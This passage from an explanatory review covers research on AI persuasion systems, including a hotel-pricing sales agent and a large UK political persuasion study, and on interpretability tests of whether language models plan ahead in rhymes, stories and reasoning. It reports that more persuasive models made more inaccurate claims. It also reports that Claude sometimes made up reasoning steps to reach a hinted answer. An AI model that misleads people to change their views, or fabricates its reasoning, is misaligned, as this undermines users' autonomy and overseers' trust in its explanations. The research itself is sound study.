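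Zhang and colleagues then gave the simulated residents firmer obstacles to leaving and DiPS better descriptions of its strategies. DiPS now succeeded in 92% of simulated conversations, and plain prompting in 88%. Picking a strategy at random each turn succeeded in 78%, and using one unsuitable strategy throughout succeeded in 51%.

Choosing the right strategy clearly mattered in this simulation, but choosing one strategy is different from planning a sequence of them. Each conversation in the training data used a single strategy throughout, so the network could learn which strategy suited which kind of resident but had no examples of when to switch. A useful comparison would be a system that identifies the kind of resident early and then keeps to one suitable strategy.

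### A sales agent with real customers

Fliggy, Alibaba's travel company, has tested an agent in its actual business that contacts hotel managers and tries to persuade them to change their room prices. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the agent's language model, Qwen3-32B, with a reward from three sources: a model trained on people's preferences scores each reply, another model judges qualities such as tact and progress through the sales procedure, and simple rules check prices and forbidden terms.

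The preference score is the main part of the reward. The judge and the rules together produce an adjustment E between −100 and 100, which changes a positive preference score as follows:

reward = preference score × (1 + E/100)

With a preference score of 2, an adjustment E of 50 raises the reward to 3, and an adjustment of −50 lowers it to 1. For negative scores, the formula reverses the sign before E so that good behaviour reduces the penalty. The developers can correct faults quickly this way because they don't need to collect new preferences. For example, when the agent used the internal term "work-order" with customers, they could simply add a rule against it.

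The company compared the agent with its existing dialogue system in 9,653 real conversations. The share of managers who responded after the opening message rose from 46.72% with the existing system to 58.86% with the agent, and the share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.32% to 25.26%. According to Zeng and colleagues, human sales staff do about as well as the agent.

This is much stronger evidence of success than a simulated test, because the managers had their own money at stake. It is weak evidence of planning across turns, because most of the extra agreements seem to have come from getting more managers to respond to the opening message, and that response can't depend on any later move. The rate of agreement divided by the rate of response rose only from about 41% for the old system to 43% for the new one, though this calculation is rough because one conversation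 can cover several price requests.

The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of reward training. The existing system worked by identifying the customer's intent, so the new agent may have done better partly because it used a modern language model. The company did not run a customer test of the same model without reward training, because other versions did not meet its stability and compliance requirements.

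### Changing political opinions

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested political persuasion on 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers instructed 19 language models to argue for assigned positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

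The average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained. The models therefore moved people towards an assigned goal much more often than chance would explain, whether or not they intended to.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to persuade in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. In the second, they trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict from the conversation so far how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected one, much as FUDGE's classifier guided the choice of each word.

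They also compared eight prompts with different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. The most effective prompt told the model to provide facts and evidence. The next table gives, in percentage points, the effects of several changes. "Open models" are versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
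|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reward model chooses replies, leading commercial models | +0.63 | not given |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Prompt to use facts, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 | lower |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

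The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match the older GPT-4o. It helped commercial models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter. The last change in the table, which came from OpenAI's general training rather than training for persuasion, had a larger effect than either of the researchers' methods.

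More persuasive conversations usually contained more factual claims, and more of these were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Telling an open model to make up facts increased the number of false claims but did not make it more persuasive. The models may simply have made more errors as they tried to supply more facts.

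All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier. The effect sizes may understate what current models can do, since a 2026 paper is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

### Planning across turns or better single replies

The content of individual replies can explain much of the political result. Across prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. A model could achieve this by putting more facts into every message, without planning ahead in the conversation.

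Conversations changed opinions 41% more than a single 200-word message by the same model for GPT-4o, and 52% more for GPT-4.5. But a conversation also takes longer, contains more information and lets the model answer objections as they come up, which could explain the difference even if no early message prepared for a later one.

The reward model predicted the eventual change in opinion, so it could have favoured a question that achieved nothing immediately but made a later argument more effective. It could also have favoured whichever reply contained the most facts. On open models, it did increase the number of claims, by 1.15 per conversation.

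Ma and colleagues come closer to separating these explanations by dividing the credit for a reply between the dialogue act and its wording:

credit for the act = value after choosing the act − value before

credit for the wording = value after choosing the wording − value after choosing the act

Suppose a donor has a 40% chance of giving. If the program decides to explain how the charity works, the chance rises to 50%, averaged over possible wordings. A clumsy explanation lowers it to 45%. The act of explaining then gets a credit of +10 percentage points, and the wording gets −5.

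To estimate these values, Ma and colleagues returned the simulated donor to an earlier point and tried two acts with two wordings each. Training without separate credit gave worse results on all three of their tasks. On the donation task, 40% of donors promised to give, compared with 46% when training used separate credit. Each figure comes from only 100 conversations, so the difference could be chance. The method also can't show whether an act worked immediately or by preparing for a later one, because both raise the chance of a donation.

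A direct test of whether looking ahead makes replies more persuasive would use the same language model and the same number of candidate replies in two conditions. In one, a reward model would choose the reply with the largest predicted change in the person's opinion by the next turn. In the other, it would choose the reply with the largest predicted change by the end of the conversation. If people changed their minds more in the second condition, looking ahead would be the likely reason.

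Another test would vary which part of the conversation the planner controls. Suppose controlling only the first half adds 2 points of persuasion and controlling only the second adds 3. If controlling both adds about 5, the halves may be working independently, but if it adds 9, the early moves are probably making the later ones more effective. Both tests would need large groups of people assigned at random, as in the political study, because researchers can't return a real person to an earlier point in a conversation.

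## Planning inside the model before the words appear

A language model can achieve its goal in a conversation without planning ahead, if a separate planner chooses the moves or each reply is persuasive by itself. Researchers therefore examine the model's internal activations to find out whether it prepares for words it has not yet written. Implicit planning is planning that exists only in these activations.

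Most of the experiments use rhyming couplets. The first line limits how the second can end, several words before the model gets there, and a program can check the rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 5,120 numbers. A mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state for the latest token.

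A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a hidden state. A simple probe calculates

probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

where h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers learned from examples, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For instance, a probe might look at the end of a poem's first line and predict the last word of the second.

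Probes only read information from the hidden state. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what the model then writes. In activation steering, they add a chosen list of numbers to the hidden state. In activation patching, they replace it with the hidden state from a different text.

Feature circuits give a more detailed picture. A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many purposes. Researchers therefore train an extra network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of the model's computation using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit" or the end of a line of verse. A feature circuit is a diagram of how features strengthen or weaken one another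 as the model produces a particular token. Researchers can test the diagram by switching a feature off or turning it up.

### Why a readable future is not yet a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that being able to predict a model's later tokens from a hidden state is not enough to show that the model is planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict its output many tokens ahead, but writing the sequence takes no planning. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

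They require two things of a plan, and both are claims about causes:

- In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or idea exists early and causes it to appear.
- In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to it.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

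A model could write the gardener story with forward planning alone. It might settle on the gardener as the culprit in the first sentence and still give the clock, the boot and the letter no role in the plot. In the nephew story, the choice of culprit would also have to lead the model to write that the clock stopped. Backward planning is therefore the internal counterpart of a sign visible in the text, namely that earlier passages prepare for the goal.

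### The rabbit couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected it to write most of a line without regard to the rhyme, then look for a last word that both rhymed and made sense.

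The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features and traced the circuit back from "rabbit" to the newline token that ends the first line. There, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. When they injected a feature for "green" there, taken from a different poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green" at other tokens, but the last word was affected only when they did this at the newline.

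These changes are evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit behind the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The "rabbit" features strengthened a group of comparison features, which make phrases such as "like a" more likely. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also removed the comparison from the line.

The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. This figure measures only how the lines ended, and some lines prepared for the ending much better than others. After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the meadow makes the colour natural. After a first line about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would fit.

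The couplet is strong evidence that this model can plan a line, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan or the transcoder missed some of the features. The method also worked well on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

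### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and few people can examine a commercial model's activations. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes. To steer a model from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they calculated

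steering vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state for "-ain" lines − average hidden state for "-ick" lines)

and added the result to the hidden state of one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and token where this worked best.

Almost every model then produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally produced the correct one. The words before the rhyme also changed. Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

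To test whether the changed lines prepared for the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. A model that completes "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light" must be responding to those words, because the rhyming line is gone. If the model had improvised the rhyme at the end of the line, the earlier words should be no more likely to suggest "-ight" words than a line from any other couplet.

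Every model did better than this chance level. Steered lines suggested the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines suggested the original. Maar and colleagues conclude that all these models plan implicitly, though the smaller ones do so more weakly.

### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest test requires the model to plan only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", which is correct only because "accountant" comes next.

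All five models did well when the right article was "a", which is much more common in English than "an". The two smallest always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose gradually with model size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

In the circuits, features for "accountant" were active before the article and strengthened features that favour "an". Switching off the noun features made "an" less likely in cases where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five greatly improved performance in cases where it had been wrong, but multiplying random features did not.

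One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose verbs to fit a later word. To write "there is 1 dog left" instead of "there are", a model must first work out the number, and "is 1" is hardly a single word. Smaller models could do the arithmetic but still wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

Couplets gave a less positive result. The largest model completed 60% of them with an exact rhyme, or about 80% if only the vowel had to match. It showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

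Hanna and Ameisen then steered the models at the end of the first line by turning down the features for the original rhyme and turning up those for another. The two largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from a steered line and from the model's original line, then had the model finish both while still steering it. If the steered line had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme there than in the original line. It was about equally likely to do so in both. When they stopped steering, the models finished about 60% of the steered lines with the original rhyme.

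### How far the two studies conflict

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 models from several families, 1 to 32 billion parameters | 5 Qwen-3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion |
| Change to the model | Average difference between rhymes, added to one token | Features for one rhyme turned down, features for another turned up |
| What the model sees when choosing the last word | The second line only | Both lines, with steering still on |
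| Comparison | How often other rhymes turn up by chance | The model's original line |
| Backward planning in couplets | Above chance in every model | Little or none |

Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive because it removes the first line, so even slight preparation in the second can raise the score above chance. Hanna and Ameisen test whether preparation helps a model that is already being pushed towards the rhyme. The success rate was 40%, which left plenty of room for improvement, so their result is good evidence that any preparation was weak. Their steering may also have been weak, because their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them.

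Maar and colleagues also removed only the last word, so a model could pass by preparing for that word just before writing it. For example, "golden" makes "light" likely however the line begins. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in a minority of couplets from their larger models, where a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features while models continued simple children's stories, larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

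The two accounts of the mechanism also agree. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the choice of words only near the end of the second line. In four examples, replacing the output of only these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. Both studies are therefore consistent with a model that can use the rhyme at any point but writes much of the line without it, then chooses the last phrase to fit the rhyme.

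Topic may also explain part of the above-chance result. A first line that ends in "night" could lead to a second line about darkness, which might then end in "light" because the word fits the topic. Steering removes much of this concern, since the first line stays the same while the second changes to fit a different rhyme. But a vector averaged over lines that end in "rain" and "pain" could encode some of their meaning as well as their sound.

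The results on "a" and "an" conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues used questions with a one-noun answer and steered 23 models toward a different noun at the question mark. All 23 then shifted between "a" and "an" to suit the new noun, which shows that a planned noun can influence the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether it does so reliably enough to produce the right article without steering. A small model can have the mechanism and still usually write "a".

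Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they run out of simpler ways to improve their predictions. They add that standard training may reduce the need to plan because, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's objection, it supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have got it wrong. Reinforcement learning may increase that need because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

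### Most models go back to the rhyme word

Changing the hidden state of the rhyme word may do little more than make the model continue as if the first line had ended differently. This could change the rhyme even in a model that doesn't plan ahead and only uses the first line to choose a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second. Steering the newline is a better test of forward planning because the newline has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues found that steering the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

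Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, probes did this much better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. The newline probes also did far better than probes on ordinary text, which predicted tokens eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

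They then used patching to test whether the models relied on what the probes had found. In one pair of prompts, the first line was either "She felt a sudden sense of fright" or the same line ending in "fear". They ran the "fright" version but replaced one token's hidden states with those from the "fear" version. When this worked, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

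The table gives the percentage of lines that took the other version's rhyme when the researchers replaced a token's hidden states in every layer.

| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. It used the rhyme word in its early layers, then switched to the newline from about layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. The other models continued to rely on the rhyme word, even where a probe could read the rhyme from the newline.

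These results come from five pairs of prompts, with 20 attempts each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the contrast between the models is too large for the small sample to explain. Model size alone doesn't explain it either, since Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are bigger than Gemma-3-27B.

A model that keeps using the rhyme word could still prepare for the rhyme, since the word is available at every step of the second line. The patching results show where the information comes from but don't show how early it starts to affect the wording. They do show that a successful probe is poor evidence of a plan, and that the arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku is not typical.

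### Tests for planning and improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out criteria for deciding case by case. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it meets two conditions:

1. The feature favours that word. More exactly, the word is among the tokens whose probability the feature raises most.
2. Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one token after it, and the planned word never appears.

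If the feature makes the word more likely but has an effect only just before the word appears, the model is improvising. If the word is already in the prompt, or suppressing the feature produces nonsense, the case counts as "can't say".

Given the same first line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nothing in its activations met both conditions. One group of features responded to sounds and another to phrases expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab", and together they favoured "habit" only at the last word. This result covers only one couplet and one planned word. The model might have prepared for the sound without choosing "habit".

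The same model sometimes planned when writing short programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 because the programming language counts from zero. A feature that favoured the later "1" was active just before the model wrote a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

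This is suggestive, but closing the bracket would remove the "1" regardless of why the model closed it. The test would give the same result if a feature favoured both the comma and the "1" for unrelated reasons. A stronger test would be to change the planned number and check whether the code before it adapted.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the newline result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one test, Gemma 2 2B had to write the last line of a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about". Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the newline, hoping to change the rhyme. Across four poems, "around" began the new line in 703 of 720 attempts. One result was "Around the town, she went about." The injection strongly affected the next word, but the line still ended with the original rhyme.

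Jacopin may have picked the wrong features, because he chose them for the words they make more likely instead of tracing them back from a finished poem. He therefore replaced the newline's entire hidden state, in every layer, with one from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing, a difference that could be chance. He describes this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it. His result agrees with Ma and Rui's finding that small models don't use the newline.

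Training to follow instructions seems to strengthen planning. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than versions without that training. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B still planned when programming, but less effectively.

All these models are much less capable than the best current ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so today's leading models may well plan further ahead. Most researchers, however, have no access to those models' activations.

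### Looking ahead in stories

Writing a detective story can require planning its solution many chapters ahead, much further than the few words needed for a rhyme. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this distance in events instead of words. For the study, four open models with 24 billion to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story".

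Another language model divided the 2,000 stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by the kind of change it involved:

- an internal change, in what a character thinks, feels or wants;
- a social change, in relations between characters;
- a change in the world of the story, such as a fire or a stolen ring.

An event could have more than one label. Three people checked 30 of the stories, and a majority of them accepted 91.9% of the events.

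At the end of each event, the researchers used probes on the model's hidden state to predict the labels of later events. For comparison, they also predicted the labels from the text alone, using another company's model to convert the story so far into a list of numbers and applying a similar probe to those numbers. If the text alone predicts the labels equally well, the hidden state may contain nothing beyond what the story already makes likely.

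The table below gives scores for predicting the next event. A perfect score is 1, and the first column is a baseline that uses only how common each label is.

| Model | Label frequency | Best prediction from the text | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

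The hidden states did best in every model. They beat label frequency for at least the next four events in all four models, and for the next nine in Gemma. But beyond the next event, they never reliably beat both predictions from text.

The longer look-ahead therefore isn't good evidence of a plan. If two friends have just quarrelled, a later social change is likely whether or not the model has planned a reconciliation. The advantage for the next event is more interesting, because the model seems to have information about what it will write that is harder to extract from the text. But this advantage was measured against two particular ways of representing the text, and Jung and colleagues note that a better one might remove it.

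The labels are also too broad to show whether the model had chosen a culprit. A probe could correctly predict a social change before the inspector exposes the nephew, but it would make the same prediction before the gardener's confession if that also changed the characters' relationships.

To steer new stories, Jung and colleagues then took the direction that their probe used to predict social events and added it to OLMo's hidden state at every token. At one strength, this raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way reduced it by 24. Doubling the strength increased both effects, but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards social events then contained no events at all.

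The same method failed in Gemma, the model whose future events were easiest to read. At higher strengths, steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, and much of the text broke down. As with the newline in couplets, researchers can't always control the model with information that a probe can read.

The success with OLMo isn't evidence of backward planning, because the researchers kept steering throughout the story and each new event could have come from the steering at that moment. Testing for a plan would require changing the hidden state once, early in the story, and checking whether later scenes prepared for a different outcome. In the nephew story, for example, researchers could replace a representation of the nephew's guilt with one of the cook's after the opening sentence. If the model were planning backwards, the clock should then disprove the cook's alibi instead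 of the nephew's.

### How far ahead written reasoning is planned

Written reasoning is a useful check on these results because each step has to lead towards an answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of two models as the models reasoned through 12 kinds of task. The models were Qwen3-32B and a smaller one that the researchers had trained on these tasks.

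In the parity task, a model has to work out whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The smaller model went through the list in writing, one digit at a time. After the second-to-last digit, a probe could predict the model's answer with an accuracy of 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, the accuracy was 0.97. The model had the whole list from the start, but the probe could reliably predict the answer only once the written count was complete.

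On questions of common sense and general knowledge, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret the early predictions as a vague first impression rather than the result of a plan.

Probes were also poor at predicting the reasoning itself. For the smaller model, a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead. On most tasks, the early hidden states were little help in predicting how long the reasoning would be. The exception was parity, where length was predictable only because longer lists take longer to count.

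These results are evidence that the model doesn't plan its reasoning in detail, but they don't show that it lacks an aim. A person can set out to count a list without knowing whether the total will be odd. With a rhyme, however, the first line already determines what the ending has to sound like.

Look-ahead may also grow as a model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters list 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Hidden states predicted nearby numbers much better than distant ones, but predictions eight tokens ahead improved greatly as the list got longer. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model is at first unsure how to continue text written by people, and settles on a plan as its own writing accumulates. The models always chose the most probable token,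 so a simpler explanation is that the lists became repetitive and therefore easier to predict.

When a prompt suggests an answer, a model can shape its reasoning to reach that answer. Anthropic gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with a hint about the answer, and the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint, making up intermediate steps that would lead to it. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes reasoning that justifies that answer, which Maar and colleagues count as implicit planning.

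## Whether finished stories show an aim

Few researchers can examine the activations of the leading models, but anyone can read what those models write. If a story has an aim, the text should contain evidence of it, such as a clue whose purpose becomes clear at the end. This is difficult to measure across hundreds of stories, because good style can easily influence a reader's general impression of quality.

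### Guessing the ending a hundred times

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, introduced a measure called 100-Endings, which tracks how hard a story's ending is to guess as the story goes on. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts the story off after a sentence. It repeats this at most sentences between 10% and 99% of the way through.
2. At each cut, the language model Qwen3-32B reads the story so far and makes 100 separate guesses about how it ends.
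3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each guess with the rest of the real story and decides whether it matches.
4. The score at that cut is the share of guesses that don't match.

The story's overall score is the average over all the cuts. A separate average covers only the last fifth of the story.

In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man, Richard, walks a guest named Rebecca home, and she invites him up to see her apartment. The story is 91.2% revealed when he thanks her for showing it to him. Of the 100 guesses made at that point, 55 matched the real ending and 45 did not, for a score of 0.45. In one matching guess, Richard reaches out only to touch the curtain, while in one that did not match, he pulls Rebecca towards him.

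### Professional stories and model stories

Sui and colleagues applied the measure to 261 stories from *The New Yorker*, 100 from each of two amateur collections, and 320 by the top ten models on EQ-Bench, a public ranking of creative writing. In that ranking, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, scores stories on 22 criteria. The table compares the two methods.

| Stories | 100-Endings, whole story | 100-Endings, last fifth | Rubric score out of 100 |
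|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

In the last fifth of a story, 61% of guesses failed for *The New Yorker*'s stories and 22% for the models' stories. When something made the ending of a model story harder to guess, the uncertainty score soon fell to 23% of its peak on average, compared with 52% in the magazine's stories. The model stories were less than half as long, but this doesn't explain the gap in the last fifth, which appeared in every group of stories of similar length.

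The rubric reverses the order and puts the models first. They lead *The New Yorker* by about three points, roughly the margin of error, although GPT-5.2 alone led by nearly six on stories of similar length. Sui and colleagues think it implausible that a model's single draft could surpass stories that professional authors revised over months, so they conclude that the rubric misses something. This reasoning is partly circular, because they also cite *The New Yorker*'s first place on their own measure as evidence for that measure.

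Other evidence also suggests that model judges are too generous. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a model judge scored 15 long model-written stories an average of 5.71 points higher than human readers did on a 100-point scale. The correlation between their scores was 0.55 overall and only 0.38 for style and creativity. Sui and colleagues also cite earlier research in which model judges favoured their own writing.

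A model's predictions may be more useful than its judgments. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) reports that every model it tested assigned a lower probability to an event when it was incoherent with the rest of the story. 100-Endings uses predictions as its guesses, but it still needs a model to judge which guesses are right.

### Checking the measure against readers

Five humanities academics rated how well six model-written stories sustained tension, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.657 with the 100-Endings scores, but with only six stories this could easily be chance. The two highest-scoring stories had nearly equal scores, 0.865 and 0.858, but the academics gave them very different average ratings of 2.6 and 4.8.

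Three of the academics also judged 600 of the guessed endings. The model judge agreed with an individual academic 62.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% between two academics and about 50% expected by chance. The judge did worst in the last third of the stories, where the academics agreed with each other most. This weakens the result for story endings, where professional and model writing differed most.

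Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions. The academics had to reject a guess unless its main event happened in the story, whereas the judge was also told to accept similar events or a matching emotional course. A systematic error by the judge could explain the gap between *The New Yorker* and the models, but random errors could not, because they would make the groups of stories look more alike.

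Such an error could arise if Qwen guesses other models' endings easily because it would have written similar ones. Sui and colleagues used Qwen only for the measurement, to keep the writer and the evaluator separate. But Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) found in *StoryScope* that models from five companies make similar narrative choices, so using a different company's model may not be enough. Having people guess the endings would settle this.

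### A plan that withholds information

Sui and colleagues then tried to make model stories less predictable. In their system, a model first breaks a well-regarded short story into seven dramatic steps and notes the technique behind each. It then adapts these steps to a new idea, producing a dense plan that states what each scene reveals or withholds, where its tension comes from and how the stakes rise. Finally, it writes the story from the plan. The researchers tested the system on 32 prompts.

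| Model | Whole story: no plan | With plan | Last fifth: no plan | With plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.606 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.697 | 0.185 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.329 | 0.443 |

All the improvements were statistically significant except GPT-5.2's over the whole story. With the plan, Sonnet's overall score nearly matched *The New Yorker*'s, but Sonnet's endings were still much easier to guess. The model judge's rubric scores did not change significantly, so the plan affected something those scores hardly measured.

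The academics' verdicts cast some doubt on the gain. For the six stories they read, the model judge's verdicts imply scores of 0.670 without the plan and 0.690 with it. Using the academics' verdicts instead gives 0.670 and 0.580, which would make the planned stories more predictable. With only three stories of each kind, this doesn't overturn the larger result, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with human judges. The system also told the model to sustain tension, and Sui and colleagues have not yet tested which part of the design produced the gain.

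### Why an unpredictable ending is not an aim

Endings were harder to guess when the model worked from a plan, even though the plan fixed the ending before the model wrote the first sentence. An easily guessed ending therefore does not show that the writer lacked a plan, because the writer may equally have pursued an aim too openly.

Suppose we cut the gardener story off just before the confession. Nothing has pointed to the gardener, so perhaps 95 of the 100 guesses are wrong and the score is 0.95. In the nephew story, the stopped clock gives an attentive reader a chance to guess the culprit, so the score might be 0.70. The measure would rank the gardener story higher, even though it has no aim. If the nephew story named the culprit on its first page, its score could fall close to zero, even if every later scene helped to expose him.

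100-Endings is therefore better evidence of how a writer manages the reader's knowledge than of whether the writer has a goal. Sui and colleagues describe unpredictability as necessary but not sufficient for tension, since an incoherent story can also be hard to predict. The score is also not a reliable guide to the quality of a single story. "The Fellow", a *New Yorker* story by Joy Williams, scored 0.403, well below the average for the models.

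The same method could test aim better if the experimenter chose the ending. A model would write one version of a detective story in which the nephew is guilty and another in which the cook is. Halfway through each, a second model or a group of readers would guess the culprit. If 30% named the nephew in his version and 10% named him in the cook's, the model would have been preparing for the chosen ending in the first half. A model that hid the clues very well could fail this test, so readers should also judge, after reading the ending, whether the clues support it, as fair play requires.

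### Planning what the reader will feel

Some recent systems plan the reader's response directly. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, trained a small model on human-written stories to predict how much suspense a reader would feel in the next passage, on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained another version to predict humour in stand-up comedy. For each passage, the system works in three steps:

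1. The small model predicts a target, such as a suspense score of 40.
2. A larger model writes six versions of the passage with that target in its prompt.
3. A third model estimates the suspense of each version, and the system keeps the closest. If the versions score 72, 65, 58, 51, 44 and 30, it keeps the one that scores 44.

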